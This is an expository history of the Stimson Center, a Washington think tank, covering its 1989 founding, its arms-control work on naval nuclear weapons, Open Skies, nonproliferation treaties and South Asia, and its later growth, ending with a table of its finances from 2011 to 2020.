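# The Stimson Center: its founding, its arms-control work and its move into technology policy

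## How Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon founded the Center in 1989

The Henry L. Stimson Center is a nonpartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies international security. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, specialists in nuclear weapons policy, founded it in 1989. Krepon ran it until 2000. He died in July 2022, according to the center's page *Michael Krepon*. Blechman chaired the board until 2007 and rejoined it in 2014. He died in June 2025, according to the center's *Help Build a Safer Future*, an appeal for grants in his name.

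The Center's early work dealt largely with arms control, meaning agreements and practices by which rival states limit, inspect or make safer the weapons they hold. Arms control is based on the assumption that the rivals will keep some weapons. Elimination is the complete abolition of nuclear weapons, which many people who favor limits think is out of reach. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to more states or groups. Confidence-building measures are more modest steps, such as a hotline between two capitals or advance notice of a missile test, meant to lower the risk of war by accident or misreading. A government can adopt them without giving up any weapons, so they remain possible when talks about the weapons themselves have stalled.

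Most of what is recorded about the founding comes from Krepon, who wrote two accounts of it. The first is *The Stimson Center's Origin Story* (2021), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. The second is a fuller account, in a memoir chapter he finished in 2022, the last year of his life. The two agree on the outline but differ in small details.

### Two careers and a failed think tank

Krepon came to nuclear weapons policy through protest. His autobiographical essay for the Center, *My Story*, describes how he learned Arabic on a government fellowship, organized students against the Vietnam War and then went to work on Capitol Hill, where he was proudest of helping his boss deny the Army money for a new kind of nerve gas weapon. Blechman took a more academic route, earning a doctorate in international relations at Georgetown and co-writing *Force Without War*, which the Brookings Institution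 published in 1978. In a profile that the Stimson Center excerpts, he said, "Avoiding nuclear war seemed like something worth doing."

They first worked together under President Jimmy Carter, when Blechman recruited Krepon to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small federal body tied to the State Department. Blechman was an assistant director there, according to the Stimson Center's biography of him. *In Pursuit of Peace* (2025), the center's notice for his memorial event, says he led the agency, but Krepon remembered Paul Warnke as the director. Krepon was the youngest office director in what he called the weakest agency dealing with nuclear dangers. He lost the job after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and spent a year at Princeton writing his first book.

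Their second job together was at the Roosevelt Center for American Policy Studies, a new think tank that Blechman staffed with Douglas Bennet, Carter's last head of foreign aid. Krepon did not name its funder and was unsure where his money came from ("Pork bellies? Not sure"). *Right Thinking Conservative Think Tanks*, in *Dissent*, identified him as Richard Dennis, a Chicago commodities trader whose seed money opened the center in 1982. Krepon said that the donor soon decided he would rather have a grassroots activist organization than a think tank working quietly on officials, and the two friends went their separate ways. This is only Krepon's side of the quarrel, but the dates fit. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives Bennet's presidency as 1981 to 1983, and Krepon must have started his six years at his next employer in 1983. The Roosevelt Center continued without them until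 at least 1986, the last year of employment for a staff member whose letters are at Georgetown University Library.

Krepon learned from the episode to beware of donors who second-guess themselves and micromanage. He did not say that it shaped the Stimson Center's finances, but it seems to have. In 1989 the founders went to several foundations that already knew their work, so no single donor could change the new organization's purpose by changing his mind.

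### The Nunn-Warner group

Blechman had meanwhile found a better way to get an idea into government. Late in 1982 a Working Group on Nuclear Risk Reduction began meeting under two senators, Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and John Warner, a Republican from Virginia. Krepon credited Blechman with setting it up. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), credited the senators and listed Blechman as a member, along with others including James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, and the retired general Brent Scowcroft. Both accounts could be true, since senators can lend their names to a panel that someone else recruits, but the committee's account, written at the time, confirms only that Blechman was a member.

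The group wanted the United States and the Soviet Union each to open a center, staffed around the clock, to watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident and stay in direct contact with its counterpart. The Pentagon had already considered a similar idea, but in April 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger judged joint crisis centers premature and recommended more modest steps, including a fax link for the hotline. His department warned that the centers might help Soviet spies and spread disinformation, and that they would add a layer to decisions when speed mattered most. The working group replied in November that better equipment was not enough, because someone in each capital had to be responsible for preventing a nuclear crisis. Nunn put the proposal into a Senate resolution in February 1984. Blechman testified at the hearing that April, and the committee backed the resolution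 without objection, although the State Department wanted to try the smaller steps first.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to expert talks at their Geneva summit in November 1985, and the two governments signed an agreement creating the centers on September 15, 1987. The centers had a narrower role than the group had asked for. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a secure channel for the notifications that other treaties require, with no role in discussing nuclear doctrine or managing a crisis. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the idea to keep Congress out of the negotiations. But according to CIA reports from the talks, the American side proposed various roles, and the Soviet side insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters.

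The narrowing would not have shocked the founders. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a report for another Washington think tank, Blechman and Krepon (1986) had advised that the centers start by exchanging data and had warned against using them to settle disputes. The Stimson Center, which republished the report, says the report won the support of Nunn and Warner, who then helped persuade the administration. The dates make this doubtful, because Nunn's resolution came two years before the report, and the report's summary mentions the study that Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed to. It is more plausible that the founders had influence earlier, in the working group. Gottemoeller and Zhukov count both men as members, and Krepon remembered helping to draft the text.

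Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centers have made war less likely. Their best example is from September 11, 2001. With a military line in the Pentagon down, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the American center to tell Moscow that the US alert was not directed at Russia.

The group also gave Blechman a model for the panels he assembled at Stimson in the 1990s. Well-known people from both parties backed a specific proposal, specialists drafted it, and the sponsors had the standing to carry it into government.

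### The case for another think tank

By 1989 Krepon had spent six years at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large Washington think tank. Senior associates there normally stayed a year or two, but he had lasted longer by raising grants for his own work. Then the Endowment's president, Thomas Hughes, made it clear that he should think about his next step. Blechman was tired of running a business from his house.

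Both men needed somewhere to go, and Krepon wrote that his aims at the outset were "more selfish than selfless." But he also thought existing organizations left room for a new one, and he explained why in his 2022 chapter, *Stimson: The First Decade*. The Carnegie Endowment did great work, he wrote, but its staff turned over too fast for it to have signature issues or continuity. Brookings was concentrating on books that mattered and stayed out of the policy debates of the moment. Small activist groups played an essential part, but everyone knew what they stood for, which limited their growth. On the right, organizations such as the Heritage Foundation supported the Reagan administration and were "thoroughly predictable." Krepon saw room for a group that would stay with a hard problem for years, belong to neither camp and try to move officials as well as public debate.

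Krepon called this way of working policy entrepreneurship, by which he meant choosing a problem, identifying who can act on it, and giving them practical steps. This fairly describes what the Nunn-Warner group had done.

The other half of the argument was timing. In the 2022 chapter, the founders make up their minds as the Berlin Wall is coming down and the Soviet Union is dissolving, and old positions for and against arms control have gone stale. This account is a little too neat, because the Center opened in August 1989, three months before the Wall fell and more than two years before the Soviet Union broke up. The Arms Control Wonk post is more believable here, because Krepon admits that the two of them had no idea how good their timing was. In *Remembering Michael Krepon*, written at the Carnegie Endowment after his death, Dalton, Perkovich and Acton (2022) recalled that the founders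 saw a need for something new as the Cold War was ending, and that acting on it "took guts and confidence." The three were friends of his writing a tribute, so their account is better evidence of the date and the founders' reputation than of whether Krepon read the market correctly.

### Money without an endowment

Blechman and Krepon asked the foundations already funding their separate projects whether they would continue if the two men joined forces. Krepon named the Ford Foundation, Ploughshares and the Carnegie Corporation, a grant-making foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. All agreed. This account relies on Krepon's word, as do those of the lease and the talks about the name.

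Blechman and Krepon started the Center with project funding, which is money given for one piece of work. They had no endowment, a sum that an institution invests so that it can spend the income as it likes, and Krepon noted in 2022 that the Center still had none. This mattered most for overhead, the rent, bookkeeping and salaries that belong to no particular project, because foundation grants covered very little of it. Krepon thought this was tolerable for a small organization but dangerous for a growing one. The founders were also taking a personal risk that neither mentioned to the other at the time. Blechman was recovering from cancer, and Krepon had been in the hospital with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that had begun to shut down some of his organs.

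The Center was to share offices with Defense Forecasts, Inc. (DFI), a for-profit consulting firm Blechman had founded in 1984. Krepon reasoned that if the think tank faltered and the business grew, the two men could still get by. They discussed his working on DFI projects and joining its board, but he decided to stay on the nonprofit side. The arrangement had an obvious weakness, since DFI depended largely on government contracts while the Center offered the government independent advice. In the mid-1990s, the board formally separated the two organizations.

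### Whose name to use

Krepon wanted a memorable name and thought most Washington think tanks had interchangeable ones. The Roosevelt Center, despite its troubles, had shown that a person's name could stand for a set of issues and an attitude toward them. He proposed naming the new center after Henry L. Stimson (1867–1950), and Blechman quickly agreed.

Stimson was a Republican lawyer from New York who prosecuted antitrust cases under Theodore Roosevelt. He was secretary of war under William Howard Taft and secretary of state under Herbert Hoover, both Republicans, then secretary of war again under the Democrats Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman. Krepon and the Center both say he served every president from Taft to Truman except Woodrow Wilson, though he volunteered as an artillery officer in the First World War, during Wilson's presidency. That count is slightly too high, because the Center's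 biography of Stimson lists no post under Warren Harding either. His service under both parties drew the founders to him, especially his appointment in 1940, when Roosevelt brought a Republican into the cabinet to help unite the country before a war.

Stimson's causes also suited the founders. As secretary of state he negotiated the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which Krepon regarded as the strategic arms control of its day, when big-gun warships held the place that missiles later did. After 1945 he turned to the abolition of nuclear weapons. According to the profile of Blechman, Stimson dedicated the rest of his life to it, but the Center's biography of Stimson says only that he resolved to work on it.

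Stimson also oversaw the building of the atomic bomb and supported its use on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, calling it "the least abhorrent choice." Critics of that decision hold that Japan was already beaten, and some add that the real aim was to influence Stalin. Krepon disagreed. He argued that Japan was beaten but still fighting fiercely, and pointed to the 12,520 American dead on Okinawa in the spring of 1945. He also had a family stake in the question, since the uncle he was named for died at Anzio. Krepon kept the condolence letter that the War Department sent to his grandmother over Stimson's signature. Yet he would not endorse the bombing either. He wrote that he never second-guessed Stimson, but that the meaning of Hiroshima for him was "never again."

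Krepon called Stimson an anti-Semite in both accounts, the 2021 post and the 2022 chapter. In the chapter he added that Stimson held racist views and, as secretary of war, did not bomb the railway lines to the concentration camps. Both founders were Jewish, with family roots in Lithuania and Ukraine, and in the post Krepon wrote that they had "a chuckle or two" over the irony. He wrote more gravely in the chapter that naming the Center after Stimson was not an easy choice, and that they considered the dark side of his character and the age he lived in before deciding to dwell on what was "positive and instructive." In their joint statement on the Center's history page, the founders mention only his international engagement and bipartisanship.

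The Stimsons had no children, so the founders had to decide whom to ask for permission. They chose McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and was then teaching at New York University. Bundy's father had been Stimson's right-hand man, and Bundy had helped Stimson write his autobiography. Bundy was intrigued but had never heard of the founders, and said he would think it over while he checked on them. He also sent them to Peter Kaminer, who had worked with Stimson as a young lawyer and later ran Stimson's old law firm. Krepon had lunch with Kaminer at his club in Manhattan, and a few days later Bundy called to say that he and Kaminer approved.

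### August 1989

Once they had some money and a name, the founders signed a three-year lease at 1350 Connecticut Avenue, beside Dupont Circle. The building reminded Krepon of the newspaper office in the old *Superman* television series. He recalled in 2021 that the office had six rooms, but in 2022 he said five and put the space at around 11,000 square feet, which seems large for five or six rooms.

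The Center opened that August. Krepon was president and chief executive and Blechman was chairman of the board, but in practice each man ran his own projects and raised his own grants for them. Blechman began with the nuclear weapons aboard Navy ships, and Krepon with inspection flights over other countries' territory. Their first two hires were Brett Lambert and John Parachini. Under the motto they chose, "Pragmatic Steps Toward Ideal Objectives," the Center could work for small measures without giving up Stimson's last cause, a world without nuclear weapons.

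## Arms-control projects of the 1990s

### Nuclear weapons at sea

When the Center opened, the US Navy carried nuclear weapons on many of its ordinary warships, in addition to the long-range missiles on its ballistic missile submarines. In a naval magazine article, *Unilateral or Bilateral Nuclear Disarmament?*, Polmar (1991) estimated that the Navy had about 2,500 of these smaller "tactical" weapons in 1990. Most were bombs and depth charges for aircraft. The other 325 or so were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which surface ships and attack submarines could fire at targets on land.

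Blechman wanted the Navy to take these nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. As Krepon summed up the case, they were useless in war and weakened the Navy's conventional forces. Polmar supplied much of the detail, although he thought the country would need some nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. A modern carrier could survive several hits from conventional cruise missiles, but one nuclear weapon might destroy it, so a nuclear fight at sea favored the Soviet Union. Every Tomahawk on a submarine took the place of a torpedo. A surface ship carrying nuclear Tomahawks might also have to stay within range of its targets when the fleet needed it elsewhere.

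In October 1990 the Center published *The U.S. Stake in Naval Arms Control*, which Blechman edited with William Durch. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, regardless of what Moscow did. Gorbachev promised the same for the Soviet fleet on October 5. The US Navy completed its withdrawal by mid-1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011).

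Blechman soon got what he wanted, but it would probably have happened without him. The Navy's stock of tactical weapons had already fallen by 31.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, and Polmar called the service "culturally" opposed to having them at sea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the Pentagon Isn't Blasting Defense Cuts*, the Navy volunteered to give up its nuclear Tomahawks, and its captains had long complained about the time and storage space such weapons required. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted a ban on ship-launched cruise missiles since the mid-1980s. The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified papers on the decision, noted that Gorbachev had made similar proposals years earlier. Other outside groups were pressing too, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Talks on Naval Nuclear Arms Urged* (1991) announced a petition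 on the subject a few months before Bush spoke.

The immediate cause was the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, which left Washington unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush's aides put the package together in about three weeks. They kept even the State Department out until the last moment, according to a study by Susan Koch cited in Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. That left little room for a think tank to contribute. Blechman knew Scowcroft from the Nunn-Warner group, so he had a contact in the administration, but neither the newspaper nor the magazine mentions the Center. The Center can fairly claim to have made the argument publicly and at length a year before the government acted.

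*Naval arms control*, an article from the Center in the journal *Arms Control Today*, welcomed the withdrawals but also urged the two governments to formalize and verify them, and to keep the weapons in storage that both would monitor. Bush did not deliver this, and the Navy would not accept verification. A senior Navy official told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had resisted removing the weapons "as long as it wasn't tied to verification," which would have meant Soviet inspectors on American submarines.

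The withdrawal was faster without a treaty, but easier to reverse. Sokov and Potter recount that the United States kept warheads for its naval cruise missiles in storage until it decided in a 2010 review to retire them. The Navy is now developing a replacement, and Virginia-class attack submarines are among the vessels due to carry it (Satam, 2026, *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile*).

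### Open Skies

Krepon's first project was Open Skies, a large-scale confidence-building measure under which states accept unarmed observation flights over their territory. A government that can photograph its neighbor's bases is less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion, and countries without spy satellites get their own pictures. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955 to the Soviet Union, which dismissed it as spying.

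President Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, and widened it to include the allies on both sides, in a speech at Texas A&M University on May 12, 1989, three months before the Stimson Center opened. In his chapter, Krepon lists promoting an Open Skies treaty among Stimson's projects and writes that the Bush administration adopted the idea, but the administration could not have taken it from the Center. Krepon may have argued for the flights earlier, while he was still at the Carnegie Endowment.

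Negotiators from NATO and the Warsaw Pact began work on the Open Skies Treaty in Ottawa in February 1990. They argued over which cameras to allow and whose aircraft to use, and their governments signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992. Outside specialists can be useful in such technical negotiations, and Krepon and his colleague Amy Smithson edited a book on Open Skies in 1992. The Center's memorial page for Krepon credits him and Blechman with "essential roles" in creating the treaty, but it doesn't include a negotiator's account, which would be needed to confirm the claim.

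The treaty, prompted by the rivalry between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2002. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other members, most of them European.

### Three treaties

In the mid-1990s, three treaties came up for decision within about two years of each other. Krepon conceded that the Center "departed somewhat" from its usual policy entrepreneurship to campaign for them, because the gains were achievable then and might not be later.

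The Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits the five nuclear weapon states it recognizes to negotiate toward disarmament and all other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1995, its members had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a fixed time. Joe Cirincione of the Stimson Center led a coalition of more than 20 groups that spent months agreeing on a common agenda, then attended the preparatory meetings and the conference in New York. Looking back after 25 years, the Center described the aim as unity, since groups that agree have more influence with governments. Some supporters of disarmament criticized permanent extension because they feared that the five nuclear powers would make less effort to disarm once they no longer had to earn the treaty's renewal.

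In May 1995 the conference extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, without a vote. Governments did the decisive bargaining. South Africa proposed a set of principles that made a permanent treaty easier to accept, and the Arab states obtained a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The Center claims "a modest share of the credit," which is its most restrained claim about the decade and probably its most accurate.

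The Center's role in the test-ban talks is harder to establish. Its staff followed the negotiations closely with American and European groups and suggested ways out of deadlocks, but the Center gives no example of a suggestion that the negotiators adopted. India blocked agreement in Geneva in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Opponents argued that a country could cheat by hiding small tests and that the United States might someday need to test its own warheads to be sure they worked.

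The Center's work on the Chemical Weapons Convention was more concrete. The treaty bans the production and use of chemical weapons, and because ordinary chemical plants can make the ingredients, it allows international inspectors into private factories. Some senators feared that inspections would expose American trade secrets. Smithson worked on the campaign, and John Parachini, one of the Center's first two employees, returned to lobby the Senate alongside representatives of the chemical industry. The alliance was sensible because it was hard for senators to argue that they were protecting companies that wanted the treaty. The industry's main trade association had already backed the convention for years, so the Center helped make the association's case but did not have to win its support.

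The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Much of that margin was due to events outside the Stimson Center. Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, endorsed the treaty on the eve of the vote. Clinton had also just made a concession to Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, by agreeing to his long-standing demand to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where Blechman and Krepon had first worked together, into the State Department.

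"We succeeded on all three counts," Krepon wrote. This is true on his own terms, because he defined the second aim as negotiating a test ban. That is a generous standard, since the ban cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States has never done so, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force in 2026. Krepon did add that success in arms control is never permanent and that all three agreements have dedicated opponents.

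The other two treaties have lasted better. The Nonproliferation Treaty is still in force with no end date, although India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile.

### The Goodpaster panel

In January 1994, while these campaigns were getting under way, the Center started a project on whether states could give up weapons of mass destruction altogether. Blechman put together a steering committee on the Nunn-Warner model. Its chairman was Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary and later NATO's supreme commander in Europe. The Center wrongly describes him as Eisenhower's national security adviser. The other members included retired officers, serving members of Congress, academics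 and Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator with a reputation as a hawk. Krepon took part, and Cathleen Fisher ran the staff work.

Activists had called for elimination since 1945, and officials had mostly ignored them. A general who had commanded NATO was harder to wave away.

The committee reached its conclusion in stages. Its first report, *Beyond the Nuclear Peril* (1995), called for a debate about long-term aims and for international talks on the safety and security of nuclear materials. The second, *An Evolving US Nuclear Posture*, came out in December 1995 after a year of discussion about what nuclear weapons were still for. The final report, *An American Legacy* (1997), recommended gradually eliminating nuclear weapons.

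The Stimson Center's *Phased Nuclear Disarmament and US Defense Policy* sets out the plan in four phases. In the first, the United States and Russia would each cut their arsenals to no more than 2,000 strategic weapons. In the second, all five declared nuclear powers would accept a limit of several hundred each. In the third, every state with nuclear weapons, declared or not, would go down to several dozen. In the fourth, they would give up the rest. The committee expected this to take a long time, perhaps decades.

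Eliminating nuclear weapons raises problems of verification and enforcement that limiting them does not. A dozen hidden bombs hardly matter while two countries have thousands of warheads each, but they could decide a war if no other country had any. An inspection system good enough for the first phase could therefore be far too weak for the last. Even if inspectors caught a violation, other governments would still have to agree on a response and carry it out against the only country with nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Planning the Future US Nuclear Force* argues against elimination in general and cites verification and enforcement as obstacles. It adds that American superiority in conventional forces gives other countries a reason to want nuclear weapons, and that elimination depends on an unlikely transformation of the world order.

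Dividing disarmament into phases partly answered these objections. People could accept the first phase without believing in complete nuclear disarmament, and the paper on phased disarmament examined the conditions that would have to hold before each step, including what would happen to allies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East that rely on American protection. This is a good answer to the charge of recklessness, but it postpones the problem of enforcement to the last phase without solving it. The objection about conventional superiority may be even harder to answer, because a United States without nuclear weapons would presumably rely more on the conventional forces that frighten its rivals.

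The Center says the panel moved elimination "from the fringes of policy debates to legitimacy" among national security officials. The panel did help make the idea respectable, but a commission appointed by the Australian government also argued for elimination in 1996. The best evidence for the Center's claim is that ten years later, in 2007, George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn, none of them a radical, publicly called for a world without nuclear weapons. Blechman had known Nunn since the early 1980s, but many other things could have influenced the four men in those ten years, including the spread of nuclear weapons to North Korea.

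### Cheating on a ban

In 2007, Blechman returned to the hard question of whether eliminating nuclear weapons was feasible and began a detailed study of it. The study led to two books in 2010, one on the technical obstacles and one on the political obstacles. For the second, the Center asked people from countries with nuclear weapons or advanced civilian nuclear industries how they saw the political obstacles.

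The project's chief researcher, Alex Bollfrass, also built a computer game about the objection that the Goodpaster panel had repeatedly faced. The player takes the part of a national leader and tries to cheat on an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons. The Center says the game demonstrated how difficult this would be. It sounds like an excellent teaching tool, since it makes the player think about everything a secret program needs and everyone who might notice. But it is weak evidence, because Bollfrass had to decide how likely inspectors were to find a hidden plant, and the two sides dispute those odds. A skeptic could make cheating easier in the same game by lowering them.

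By this time Blechman had lost patience with gradual steps. He and Max Kampelman wrote that it was "past time to ditch the piecemeal, open-ended arms control approach" of the nuclear powers. Kampelman had been Reagan's nuclear negotiator, so Blechman again had a partner whom conservatives could not easily dismiss. In *We Need Levers to Move the World Toward Disarmament*, written while Barack Obama was president, Blechman imagined the United States and Russia together approaching the rest of the world to discuss a treaty on all nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, by contrast, the panel had been content to let each phase wait for the right conditions.

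Neither approach has got far. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, which met the panel's first target if warheads in storage are not counted. The treaty expired in February 2026. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) says that governments are now without enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. It also cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, several times what the panel's second phase would have allowed.

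### India and Pakistan

Krepon stayed longest with South Asia. One friend recalled that during a huge Indian military exercise in 1986 and 1987, Krepon flew to India, talked to generals and came home convinced that war was coming. The friend bet him a lunch that it was not, and Krepon paid up. (The friend also named the wrong Indian government, so the details may be off.)

In the early 1990s Krepon began traveling to India and Pakistan with a list of confidence-building measures that the Americans and Soviets had used during the Cold War. He thought these measures had helped prevent open war and had made larger agreements easier to reach when politics allowed. The Center also brought Indian, Pakistani and sometimes Chinese officers, diplomats and scholars to Washington as visiting fellows, where they got to know American officials and, more usefully, each other.

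India and Pakistan adopted much of the list, but they adopted some of it before Krepon could have had much influence. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and in April 1991 to give notice of large military exercises. The later measures fit his account better. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and at Lahore in February 1999 their prime ministers promised to warn each other of missile tests. Within three months their soldiers were fighting at Kargil. The two countries did not reach the agreement on ballistic missile tests until 2005, and they reached one on nuclear accidents in 2007.

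Krepon said the two governments were skeptical of the measures at first and accepted them after serious crises. If he was right, the governments changed their minds mainly because of the crises, and the Center helped by having the measures written down and a group of people who understood them. A former US official wrote in a tribute that some of Krepon's efforts had produced results and others had not yet done so.

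He himself was more critical. He thought the workshops had given the two sides a common language, but he saw "no real investment" in the measures on the subcontinent, "and even less in peacemaking." He said he worked on a code of conduct for space at the same time so that he could switch between the two projects when one became too frustrating.

Later events have mostly supported his view. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. The 2005 agreement did not apply, because it covers only tests of ballistic missiles. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, and stopped after their heads of military operations spoke on a hotline that predates the Center. The following January they exchanged lists of their nuclear sites, as they have every year since 1992.

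## Growth under Ellen Laipson and Brian Finlay

### How fast to grow

Krepon wanted the Center to grow modestly, while Blechman wanted it to grow faster. Foundations funded one project at a time, so faster growth meant taking money from American and foreign governments. That made the Center's tie to DFI, Blechman's consulting firm, more awkward, because a federal agency could have ended up paying two organizations headed by the same man.

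This was why the board separated the two organizations in the mid-1990s, according to Krepon. Before he stepped down, the board also approved criteria for accepting government money. The separation was incomplete, as the Center and DFI shared premises until they rented separate space in 2006. For a time they occupied the top two floors of 11 Dupont Circle, the Carnegie Endowment's old home, where the founders split the former office of Thomas Hughes, the Endowment president who had nudged Krepon out. Blechman stopped running projects at the Center because DFI took too much of his time, but the Stimson Center says he remained chairman of its board and chief executive of DFI until 2007. This does not prove that DFI's clients influenced the Center's work, though a stricter board might have asked him to choose between the two posts.

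Krepon disliked asking individuals, companies and governments for money, and running the Center had worn him down. He stepped down as president in 2000, after eleven years, when the budget was around $3 million. Blechman had wanted the change sooner, and Krepon later agreed. Krepon stayed at the Center as a researcher until 2020.

Krepon called Ellen Laipson his successor, but she did not arrive until 2002. Neither his chapter nor her official biography names anyone who ran the Center in the two years before that.

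### Laipson and the wider agenda

The Washington Diplomat's *Stimson Center Takes Pragmatic Steps Toward Ideal Foreign Policy Goals* (2009) traces Laipson's government career before she joined Stimson. She spent a decade as a Middle East specialist at the Congressional Research Service, then worked on the National Security Council staff and as an aide to Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the United Nations. For the five years before Stimson's board approached her, she was vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the government. There she helped manage *Global Trends 2015*, a forecast of the world fifteen years ahead.

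She went after government funding actively. Krepon, who had resisted it, gave way because foundations were spending less on the Center's core subjects.

The Center's agenda also widened under Laipson, though some of that expansion began earlier. William Durch had started its work on UN peacekeeping in the 1990s, and Victoria Holt took charge of a program on peace operations in 2001. Laipson told The Washington Diplomat that the Center had played a central role in preparing the Brahimi Report, a set of proposals for reforming peacekeeping. The UN published the report in 2000, so any credit due to the Center belongs to Krepon's tenure. According to the Stimson Center, Holt left in 2009 to become a deputy assistant secretary of state. Her appointment may have given the Center as much influence on peacekeeping as any of its reports did.

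By 2009 Laipson was describing three areas of work: threats that cross borders, from biological weapons to organized crime; the regions of Asia, among which she counted the Persian Gulf; and the management of institutions, including defense budgets and peacekeeping. She called the center "a boutique, not a factory." According to the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*, she directed the Middle East program herself, which covered Gulf security and the upheavals that followed the Arab uprisings of 2011.

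The Center's work was becoming more varied. In a letter the Center published for its 25th anniversary, Laipson wrote that it had gone from being a leading forum on nonproliferation to addressing "a range of daunting 21st century transnational challenges." Richard Cronin, who ran the Southeast Asia program, had just joined a State Department advisory group on the Mekong, where dams in one country can damage fishing and farming in the next. Another team was designing tools to help park rangers in Kenya catch poachers, with partners that included the African Wildlife Foundation and Saab, the Swedish defense company. Laipson justified this as security work on the ground that poaching funds terrorism, a link that other researchers have since called weak. The Center had also launched a commission on global governance led by Albright, Laipson's former boss, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian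 foreign minister. The commission applied Blechman's method from the Nunn-Warner group to the United Nations.

There is a reasonable case for the wider agenda. Smuggling networks and rivers cross borders, and a think tank that studied only nuclear arsenals would have been competing for a shrinking pool of grants. But the founders had started the Center partly because they thought the Carnegie Endowment lacked signature issues, and by 2014 Stimson's own would have been hard to name. The best answer to that criticism is that individual programs lasted. Krepon was still working on India and Pakistan more than twenty years after his first trips with his list of confidence-building measures.

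In 2013 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Stimson Center its Award for Creative and Effective Institutions, which the Center describes as an award for "institutional genius." But the Center ran a deficit of $1.1 million that year, and two smaller deficits followed.

### Finlay and the rescued platforms

Brian Finlay became president on October 1, 2015. A Canadian, he had worked on public health and foreign affairs for his own government, then on nuclear threat reduction for an American veterans' group. *Brian Finlay Named Stimson Vice President*, a notice published under his name, describes the two programs he built in his first decade at the Center. The Cooperative Nonproliferation Program worked with two administrations and dozens of companies on the weapons left behind by the Soviet Union. Managing Across Boundaries looked for common remedies for drug smuggling, arms trafficking, human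 trafficking, counterfeiting and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A port with lax controls can let through heroin, rifles and centrifuge parts, so tightening those controls helps with all of them, and a government concerned only about drugs may pay for a measure that also slows proliferation. Finlay put so much effort into working with industry because shipping firms and manufacturers often see suspicious cargo before any official does.

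Krepon credited Finlay with "strategic mergers," but the additions look more like rescues. 38 North, a website that publishes analysis of North Korea, often based on satellite images, began at the US-Korea Institute at Johns Hopkins University. The institute closed in 2018 after the South Korean government withdrew its funding, and the website moved to Stimson. Joel Wit, one of the website's founders, appears among the Center's best-paid staff from 2019.

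The EastWest Council appears to take its name from the EastWest Institute, a New York organization for informal diplomacy that closed in early 2021. Bruce McConnell, who had run the institute, was secretary of Stimson's board by 2023.

New Security Beat, a blog about the environment and security, belonged to the Wilson Center, a think tank that Congress created and partly funded. The Trump administration dismantled the Wilson Center in the spring of 2025, and by June 2026 the Stimson Center listed the blog among its own platforms. The blog therefore most likely moved in 2025.

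Taking in a project whose host organization has failed is an inexpensive way for a think tank to grow, because the project already has an audience, staff who know the subject and sometimes funders. It also adds subjects to the think tank's agenda, but those subjects depend on which other organizations happen to fail.

### Did the Center quadruple?

The Stimson Center wrote in its notice of Finlay's death, *Stimson Remembers the Life and Legacy of President and CEO Brian Finlay* (2026), that it had "quadrupled in size" under him, but did not say how it measured size. Readers can check the claim against the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Henry L Stimson Center*. All figures are in millions of dollars.

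| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 2013 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 2015 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 2016 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 2018 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 2019 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| 2020 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
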